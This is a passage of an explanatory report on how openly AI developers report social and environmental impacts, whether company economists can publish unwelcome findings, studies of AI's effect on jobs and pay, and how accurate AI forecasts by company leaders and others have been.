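| DeepSeek (5) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| OpenAI (17) | 0.74 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
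| Anthropic (9) | 0.51 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Mistral (11) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| xAI (3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each company's average covers all its releases in the sample, so it can overstate how much a company reports now if it used to report more. Meta described its tests for bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. How openly a company reports on one kind of harm is also evidently a poor guide to how openly it reports on another. Anthropic writes at length about catastrophic danger in its risk reports, yet it scored below OpenAI and reported nothing on environmental impact or data labour.

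The researchers disclose that some of them had worked on models in the sample. One of the three lead authors, Avijit Ghosh, works at Hugging Face, but its models averaged only 0.43, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The scores also changed over time:

| Quarter | Releases | All seven | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q3 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
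| 2023 Q3 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2024 Q3 | 22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2024 Q4 | 19 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 2025 Q1 | 14 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 2025 Q2 | 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 2025 Q3 | 11 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on environmental impacts fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. The raw averages had already dropped a long way by then. They recovered a little in late 2024, then fell to their lowest level in two years. Because the mix of companies changes from quarter to quarter, the averages could fall even if no company reported less. The researchers also compared each company's releases with its own earlier ones, and found less reporting over time at Meta, Google and Anthropic.

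In the third quarter of 2025, the overall average score more than doubled, to its highest level since early 2024. Developers reported more on bias, sensitive content and privacy, but even less on the environment. The increase may not be the start of a trend, because the quarter had only eleven releases, and a single report that scored 2 on every subject would have contributed 0.18 to the average.

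### Can't measure or won't report?

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in the autumn of 2025 to find out why developers leave so much out of their reports. Five worked at for-profit companies, and the others at nonprofits, universities and a civil society group. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews can suggest motives but can't establish how common those motives are.

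An interviewee who works on model design at an American company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The interviewee also said that the company downplays bias because of the political climate. Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which firms don't want to look bad.

Half of the launch reports covered sensitive content, more than covered any other social effect. A university researcher explained that companies fear for their reputations and already treat toxic output as a corporate risk. This is to be expected from the earlier inequality, since a chatbot that insults a customer hurts its developer more than one that strains a distant power grid.

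Other interviewees described practical obstacles. One said that designing new ways to measure social effects takes an enormous amount of time. Another said that some providers of computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes environmental effects harder to calculate.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps in reporting on privacy and data labour to missing methods, and the decline in environmental reporting to changed incentives. If any developer has already published such information on privacy or data labour, a lack of methods can't fully explain why others haven't.

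Much of the evidence here comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies by how many of 100 kinds of information each disclosed. IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Anthropic's score appears as both 43 and 46.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the two averages aren't comparable because only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, puts the share of companies that agreed to submit a report at 30%, down from 74% a year earlier.

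The evidence points to incentives as the reason companies disclose little about their environmental impact. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Ten of the 13 companies, including Google and Amazon, disclosed none of the key environmental information. Google and Amazon use their own computing clusters, so they don't depend on a supplier for the figures. In Reuel and colleagues' regression, universities and nonprofits had roughly four times industry's odds of a higher score on environmental costs, though they usually have less money for such work.

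Apart from any embarrassment, frontier developers may want to hide their energy use from competitors because it can reveal how much computing power they put into a model. IBM's model cost an estimated $10 million, so IBM had less to hide from them.

A lack of methods better explains why developers don't report more about privacy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the standardised data needed to track privacy and fairness over time does not exist. Outsiders have tested particular models for privacy leaks, so developers could report more than they do, but readers would have trouble comparing the results.

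Data labour seems to deserve a different verdict from the one Reuel and colleagues give. A company or its contractor knows what it pays its data workers and where they live, and there are published standards for judging their working conditions. IBM earned the transparency index's point for disclosing its practices, and other developers could presumably disclose theirs if they had a reason to.

Business customers can give developers a reason to disclose more. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building on someone else's model asks more questions because it takes on some of the model's risks. The law firm that buys the office model could ask about invented figures and data protection before signing a contract, but it has little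 reason to ask what will happen to the graduates it no longer hires.

A legal duty to report would probably work quickly for environmental impact and data labour, because companies have the figures or could demand them from suppliers. For privacy, people first have to agree on what to measure. Effects on employment are harder still to report, because the developer would need its customers' hiring records as well as its own usage data.

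### What company researchers study

Companies also publish research papers, which might cover the social questions that system cards omit. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

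The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight areas of risk:

| Area | Company papers | University papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 4.0 |
| Marketing and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 6 | 16 | 2.7 |
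| Auditing, documentation and standards | 7 | 15 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 | 2.3 |

Companies published almost as many papers as the universities on invented facts and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, but far fewer on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. Medicine fits this pattern less well, since hospitals are customers too, but universities with medical schools have an advantage in medical research. No paper in the sample dealt with addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, even though lawsuits had already raised both.

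Universities did not do much better overall: the eight areas made up 6% of their papers and 4% of company papers. Companies devoted a larger share of their research to safety and reliability in general, 16% compared with 12%. They concentrated on making models behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release, and left ethics and bias largely to academics.

Strauss and colleagues attribute these priorities to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with human extinction. The counts are consistent with both explanations but can't distinguish between them. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, and the researchers excluded system cards. None of the eight areas covers job losses. The hiring papers concern matters such as using AI to select candidates, so they wouldn't help predict how many trainees a law firm will hire.

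### Have developers reported more in 2026?

Reuel and colleagues' scores end in the third quarter of 2025, before the release of any current frontier model. The closest later evidence is the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies. The report reviews more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 developers. It finds that the public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index is one example. Developers have also begun to warn publicly about risks to entry-level workers, the closest this reporting comes to addressing the office model's trainees.

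The same review finds that the public still doesn't know how common harms, serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are. Developers report environmental effects in different ways, which makes comparison difficult, and they have published no research on the abuse of data workers or on how they source that labour. This mixed result may be too favourable to the industry, because the 13 developers listed in *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) do not include xAI, which came last or joint last in both sets of scores.

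The evidence on system cards is more limited. Stanford HAI reports that developers of frontier models rarely publish results on tests of fairness, privacy and similar matters. Neither review scored the 2026 cards individually, so they don't show whether the partial recovery of late 2025 has continued. System cards can include social effects, and Wan and colleagues point to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 card on sensitive conversations. They also note that OpenAI discloses much more than Anthropic about effects on mental health after release. A similar addendum for the office model could report how many customers had handed over whole assignments, and whether they still employed juniors to check the work.

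Developers may be sharing more with governments than with the public. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly provide for private disclosure. That may be sensible for security flaws, since publishing them could help attackers. But it would be a poor substitute for public reporting on employment, because university economists and graduates would still depend on what the company chose to publish.

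## Can a company's own researchers publish bad news?

Suppose an economist at a company that makes an AI model for office work notices in its usage records that law firms no longer give junior lawyers the assignments they used to start with. University economists can't repeat her work without those records, so the public will learn of her finding only if the company lets her publish it. OpenAI's economists have had a dispute with management over permission to publish.

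### The dispute at OpenAI

In December 2025 WIRED, citing four people, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research with negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, a member of the economic research team, had left in September. According to WIRED's sources, he wrote in an internal farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that at least one other member of the team had left.

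OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, in 2024. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a growing team could publish more papers and still leave out the most unfavorable results.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's departure in an internal message that WIRED saw. Kwon wrote that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but argued that because OpenAI releases AI as well as studying it, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". That principle is reasonable for a manager, but applied to publishing, it could mean that a problem stays unpublished until the company has a response. OpenAI can do little about some problems, such as a law firm that stops hiring trainees.

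The economists' reporting line adds to the doubt. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former political operative known for damage control. The economists therefore work under someone whose job is to win over governments and the public, though that doesn't prove that anyone altered a result.

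They had previously worked under Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research and then its team on readiness for artificial general intelligence. He resigned in October 2024 and explained his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote that so many people now reviewed the company's output that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable, and had helped write OpenAI's own rules, but for him they had "become too much". He also left because he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI and wanted to be less biased. He wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was sure he had not entirely succeeded, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

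Brundage was not hostile to OpenAI. He encouraged people to work there, and Sam Altman commented on a draft of the post, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his future work. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

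Brundage's post is first-hand and mild, while the later account, covered by eWeek and Gizmodo, is harsher but rests mostly on anonymous sources. Neither identifies a study that OpenAI buried. But a company can discourage bad news without burying studies, because researchers will start fewer awkward papers if each one has to go through several rounds of review.

### What OpenAI's economists have published since

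In April 2026 the team published OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, which sorts American jobs into four groups. According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), 18% of jobs face the highest near-term risk of automation, 24% could shrink though people still lead the work, 12% could grow, and 46% face the least immediate change. The economists caution that these figures are not forecasts of job losses.

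Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* reported that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively high risk. But by the same figures, 42% of jobs are in groups that AI could automate or shrink, three and a half times the share in groups that could grow. The team also found that workers in the riskiest jobs use AI more than other workers do for the tasks most central to their work. More reassuringly, unemployment had risen less among these workers than among those facing the least change.

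OpenAI's economists can therefore publish uncomfortable numbers, at least in a paper with a calm message. Chatterji kept to that message at a European Central Bank forum in June, where he argued that AI doesn't necessarily replace people in the tasks it can do, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*. He may well be right, and his team's caution is good economics, but outsiders can't tell whether the team would have been free to publish an alarming result. The economists write in *The "How" and "Why"*, a post about their research programme, that a small team inside an AI lab can't be "the sole source of truth".

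### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute in March 2026 by merging three research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effect on jobs. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised that the Institute would report "candidly" on what only the builders of frontier systems can know.

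Its first hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, leads its work on AI and the rule of law. Korinek can return to his university post, which should make it easier for him to object if somebody blocks his work.

The Institute's agenda, which Anthropic published in May, covers the spread of AI through the economy, security threats, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and AI that speeds up AI research. It promises more frequent and detailed usage data and a monthly survey of how people think AI is affecting their work. It also says the research will shape the company's own decisions and increasingly inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped develop the agenda. If an economist found that juniors were losing their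 first assignments, the finding could therefore reach trustees who own no shares in the company.

Anthropic keeps the Institute apart from its lobbyists, who work in the public policy team. That is better than the arrangement reported at OpenAI. But the Institute's head, Jack Clark, is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. Even after the donations the co-founders have pledged, he has far more at stake in Anthropic's success than Lehane's economists are likely to have in OpenAI's. Neither the launch announcement nor the agenda gives researchers a right to publish something that management would rather keep quiet, so they have to rely on the people who promised candour to keep their word.

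Anthropic's staff can evidently contradict its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that its research had so far found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, and that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, describes the company as straddling two positions.

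This suggests that McCrory had some freedom, but his main finding was good news that could reassure customers and legislators four months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He also reported that hiring of young people had weakened in the jobs most exposed to AI, which is closer to the bad news in the example. But Stanford researchers had already published similar evidence, so Anthropic revealed little by agreeing with them.

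There is less evidence about the other large companies. Like Anthropic, Microsoft has published research based on its own usage data, using conversations with its Copilot assistant to score how well AI applies to different occupations. Meta's findings on teenagers became public through a leak, which is better evidence of how it treated unwelcome research than any publication policy could be. Google DeepMind's parent has usage records from some of the world's most popular products, but economists comparing measures of AI's reach into different jobs still work mainly with data from Anthropic and Microsoft.

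### How conversations become economic data

The Anthropic Economic Index starts with a sample of conversations with Claude. The fourth edition used 2 million of them from free and paid services, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). Claude itself matches the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in several hundred occupations. O*NET lists 20 to 30 tasks for most occupations, each rated for importance.

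To study employment, Anthropic's economists turn these matches into a score for each occupation. According to Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, they also use estimates of whether a language model could at least double the speed of a task. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's final score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of its work, weighted by importance, that people have been doing with Claude.

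A simplified version for paralegals has four tasks: reviewing documents (importance 5), drafting memos (4), interviewing clients (4) and organising files (3). If people often use Claude for the first two, the score is 9/16, or 0.56. If Claude misclassifies the memo-drafting as general editing in another occupation, the score falls to 5/16, or 0.31.

Such mistakes matter because a conversation seldom shows who the user is. A request to summarise a contract might come from a paralegal, a senior partner or a tenant about to sign a lease. The score also leaves out what people do with other companies' models, and it can't show whether anyone used the summary or whether the firm then hired one fewer trainee.

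Anyone can download the scores and combine them with other data, but checking how Claude sorted the conversations is much harder because the conversations are private. Outsiders can compare the results with other measures, but the correlation between Anthropic's scores and those based on Microsoft's Copilot is only 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One set of scores accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. Some disagreement is natural because Claude and Copilot have different users, but researchers could reach a different conclusion just by switching from one company's data to the other's.

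### What Apollo found with it

That comparison comes from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), which combined scores from Anthropic's index with government data on pay and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Edlich and Slok both work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5. Only 11 did, including computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry workers. The 11 occupations employ about 5.8 million Americans.

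The researchers compared how pay changed in exposed and less exposed occupations after ChatGPT arrived, using this equation:

log(real wage) = α + β × (post × exposure) + occupation effect + year effect + error

"Post" is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before. The occupation effect removes permanent differences, such as programmers always earning more than clerks, and the year effect removes changes that affect everyone, such as a recession. β is the remaining change in pay associated with exposure.

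The researchers estimated β at −0.067, which they described as a 6.7% decline in real wage growth. If pay in other occupations rose by 10% between the two periods, pay in the exposed ones would rise by about 3%. They estimated the total loss at $28 billion a year, or roughly $4,800 per worker. They found no statistically significant effect on employment.

Whatever its faults, the study shows why a company should release its data. Edlich and Slok published it in the same month that McCrory reported no significant effect on the labour market. Both could be right, because McCrory had focused on unemployment while Edlich and Slok looked at pay. These outsiders found worse news by asking a different question, which they could do only because Anthropic had made the scores public.

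However, Apollo has a financial interest in businesses adopting Claude. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that Apollo was among the investors in a new firm that would help companies build Claude into their core operations. The study carries a general disclaimer that Apollo may hold investments at odds with its analysis. It's hard to say which way this interest would bias the study, because a finding that employers keep the gains from AI could attract business customers but also provoke legislators.

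The design is a bigger problem than the funding. The main estimate is 6.7%, but it falls to 1.9% when the researchers set the cut-off for high exposure at 0.4, and to 1.7% at 0.6, where it is no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok write that the main result "sits between these estimates" and call it robust, but it is more than three times either figure. If AI were holding down pay, the effect should also be larger in the most exposed jobs.

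A mismatch in the method may explain the gap. The paper describes exposure as a yes-or-no variable, but such a variable could not have produced the paper's estimate for blue-collar jobs, because none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. At least part of the analysis therefore seems to use the exposure score itself. If the main estimate does too, 6.7% is the difference between a job with a score of 1 and a job with a score of 0, though no occupation in the study scores above 0.75. The difference between the 11 exposed occupations and the rest would then be about 3%.

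The timing of the pay gap also complicates the finding. Among the five most exposed occupations, only computer programmers lost real pay between 2022 and 2024. Customer service representatives, who make up nearly half of the exposed workers, gained 2.6%, while the average occupation in the study gained 0.4%. Some of the gap may have opened before 2023, when the pandemic was disrupting pay, or only in 2025. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the pandemic's aftermath may have affected their results.

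Their most dramatic figure, a 24.3% decline for service workers, comes from a small sample. They advise caution in the text but give the number in the abstract without any warning. Medical transcription, which employs about 0.03% of workers, is the only one of the 11 highly exposed occupations in the service group. The review of drug trials found that conclusions there also tended to go further than the results.

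The reassuring result on employment is just as uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from a 21% fall in employment in exposed occupations to an 11% rise. Average pay could also hide the harm in the example. If law firms stopped hiring juniors, average pay would rise because the remaining staff would be more senior and better paid.

Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reported the $28 billion loss as a finding. A fairer reading is that pay in a few exposed occupations may have lagged somewhat, for reasons the study can't separate. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* (March 2026), a review of the early research, had already called claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature.

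### How much of the debate rests on company data

Apollo's study depends on AI companies at several points. A business partner of Anthropic wrote it, using records of Claude conversations that Claude itself had sorted. The scores also draw on estimates from a 2023 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers, who had GPT-4 rate which tasks a language model could speed up. An error at any of these stages could affect the final number, though none of this makes the result wrong.

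Such dependence is common in the studies that reach the public. TechEquity's *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026) reviewed 28 widely cited studies of AI and job losses. Thirteen concluded that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, thirteen that the effect is unclear, and two that new jobs will make up for the losses. According to TechEquity's online summary of the review, *AI & Jobs*, more than half of the first thirteen used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. Some of the most cited studies used only data from AI companies. The studies that found the effect unclear tended to use a wider range of sources, including workers and the businesses that adopt AI.

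TechEquity is an advocacy group and openly argues that talk of unstoppable AI suits employers who want an excuse for layoffs. It chose studies that journalists cite often, and journalists like alarming results, so the thirteen-to-two split doesn't fairly represent all research. The review is more useful for showing where the widely quoted numbers come from. It also suggests that relying on company data doesn't always make the news milder, because an AI model asked what AI can do may overrate it.

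TechEquity points out another weakness in most exposure studies. These studies treat a job as a list of tasks and assume that an employer will replace a worker whose tasks AI can do. The office model may be able to review a contract and draft a memo, but a law firm might still want a trainee to do both, because it will need senior lawyers later.

### Telling research from advocacy

Researchers who preregister a study publish their question and method before they look at the data, which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. Edlich and Slok took their 0.5 cut-off from the consulting firm PwC, so they may not have chosen it for its effect on the result, but a preregistered plan would have removed the doubt. The Anthropic Institute has taken a small step towards this by publishing its research questions, including how people will become experts if AI does the junior work. Outsiders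 can save the list and ask in a year or two what became of each question. But a question binds researchers much less than an analysis plan does, and Anthropic says it will keep revising the agenda.

Publication rights would protect the economist who found that juniors were losing their first assignments. Her contract could let her publish after, say, 60 days, and allow the company to remove only personal data, trade secrets and details that would help attackers. Brundage was willing to accept some limits, which suggests that researchers could accept this rule. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could hear appeals. Without such a right, a researcher who disagrees with management can either give in or resign, and resigning means losing access to the data.

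Outsiders also need enough access to repeat the work. Apollo's economists could use the public scores to study their own question, but they couldn't check whether Claude had put the conversations in the right categories. That is the most important step, and the company still controls it if outsiders can see only the scores. Statistical agencies already let approved researchers use confidential records in secure facilities, and an AI company could do the same with a sample of conversations.

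A company's record of publishing findings against its own interest is the hardest sign to interpret, because news that alarms legislators may please investors. The most convincing findings would be unwelcome to nearly everyone the company wants to please, including legislators, investors and customers. One example would be a report from the office model's developer that its own customers had cut their trainee intake by a third and lost much of the savings to the model's mistakes. The developer would deserve even more credit if it published this before an outsider found out.

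## How good are developers' forecasts?

Frontier developers test their models early and hold the usage records, and their staff also know what colleagues plan to build next. The developer of the office model might know in January that its September release will review a whole contract without corrections from a junior lawyer, while law schools would not find out until September. The developer could also act in January, by delaying the release, raising the price or warning its customers, before a legislature had finished arranging hearings.

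The policy researcher Jade Leung made an early case for relying on this knowledge in a 2018 talk, *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019). She argued that states write rules as if technology stood still, and that officials who don't understand a new technology either clamp down out of fear or act too late. Companies, she said, have experts and real-time information, and already work across borders. She thought even a company that cares only about profit has reason to behave well, because bad behaviour invites costly regulation and drives away customers and staff. She cited companies that make DNA to order, which began screening customers for malicious intent a couple of years before US policy adopted the practice. She added that companies can't do the job alone, since they can't pass laws, their interests sometimes diverge from the public's, and somebody else has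 to check compliance.

Amodei's June 2026 essay on AI policy makes the best-known current argument that developers saw the trend early. But he also admits that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected dangerous capabilities without knowing what form they would take or how best to test for them. He warns that if a company fixes its list of safety requirements in advance, it will very likely spend 95% of its effort on requirements that hardly matter and leave some of the biggest risks off the list. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. If developers can foresee the trend but not the particulars of their own models, they will probably find it even harder to foresee the effects on law firms.

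### Capability and revenue

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). One way to test expertise is to record forecasts and compare them with what happens. People with the best records on geopolitical questions are called superforecasters.

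In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with results up to the autumn of 2026. The forecasts were his own and those of superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders. Some came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd had joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
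|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
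| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel did, so the typical forecaster missed by even more on the first two tests in the table. Academic researchers did worst on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

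Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that the leaders' predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if read as predictions for the next six to 18 months. People who dismissed these executives as salesmen therefore misjudged AI capabilities more than people who believed them.

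*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, reaches a harsher verdict because it counts a prediction as wrong if it hasn't come true by its deadline. By September it had settled five predictions and counted four as misses, three of them by heads of AI companies. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. By June 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies. Todd's allowance for delay would make Amodei's forecast nearly right, but the Ledger counts it as a miss. Five predictions are too few to show which leaders to trust, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones.

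Todd's scoring has limits. The leaders made many of their predictions in interviews, usually without probabilities, so a scorer has to decide which remarks count and what they meant. His results also come from a single period of unusually fast progress. If progress had stalled in 2025, the leaders' forecasts would have looked worse than the superforecasters'. A single cause, such as better training methods, could also raise the scores for both mathematics and programming, so the rows of the table are not independent tests of judgment.

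Experts had less of an advantage in an older tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Many questions were about other subjects, such as climate and pandemics, so the tie doesn't show that knowing about AI is useless for forecasting it.

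Companies also control part of what they predict. A developer chooses when to release a model, what to charge and which tests to train for, and a bold forecast can attract the investment that makes it come true. If the developer of the office model predicted that 1,000 law firms would adopt it within a year, it could halve the price shortly before the deadline to reach that number. A company that keeps hitting such targets has shown that it can carry out its plans, but this is weaker evidence of foresight. Companies can still miss targets they have some control over, as OpenAI did recently when its revenue fell short of its own hopes.

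Todd and most of the other forecasters did correctly predict that there would be no large effects on employment or economic output by now. In 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while", even though he expected rapid technical progress.

### The warning about office jobs

Amodei had made a much more dramatic prediction in a May 2025 interview with Axios. The resulting article, *Behind the Curtain* (2025), reported his view that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and might push unemployment to between 10% and 20%, both "in the next one to five years". The quoted words are the journalists' paraphrase of Amodei. Counting from the interview, that period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030.

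The unemployment forecast is easy to check because governments publish the rate every month, although a recession could also push it to 10%. The jobs forecast is harder to check because no standard statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", and the sentence doesn't specify a country or whether new junior jobs would offset the lost ones. The biggest problem is the word "could", which fits a probability of 5% as well as 90%.

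Amodei said critics accused people like him of hype, and AI companies do have commercial motives for raising alarm. But in the same interview he suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, and pointed out that it was not in his economic interest. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales, the tax would cost the company about $500 million a quarter.

Amodei's emphasis has changed since 2025. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the changes. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and they become about ten times as productive. In June he wrote that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. A person can reasonably hold all these views as possibilities, but together they cover almost any outcome,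 from the soaring unemployment he predicted in 2025 to the continued employment he described in May 2026.

The deadline has also become less clear. In November 2026, 18 months after the interview, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) still gave the window as five years. Its summary refers to AI replacing "some" entry-level office jobs, where Axios had written "half". Counted from the new article, the five years would end in November 2031, so repeating the warning without its original date pushes the deadline back.

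### What had happened by late 2026

American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, a month after the window opened. The best evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with June 2026.

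Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than letting more of them go, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. This looks much like what the office model would do to trainees. Overall employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%.

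Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they add that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method. Two other findings suggest that AI plays a part. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. That last distinction relies on Anthropic's Economic Index, so even the leading independent study depends partly on a developer's data.

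Other studies disagree about young workers but agree that total employment has held up. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms. A sluggish job market might explain some of the fall in hiring, because workers who stay in their jobs leave fewer vacancies.

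Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, whom the Stanford team cites, had found no widespread decline in AI-exposed American jobs in 2025.

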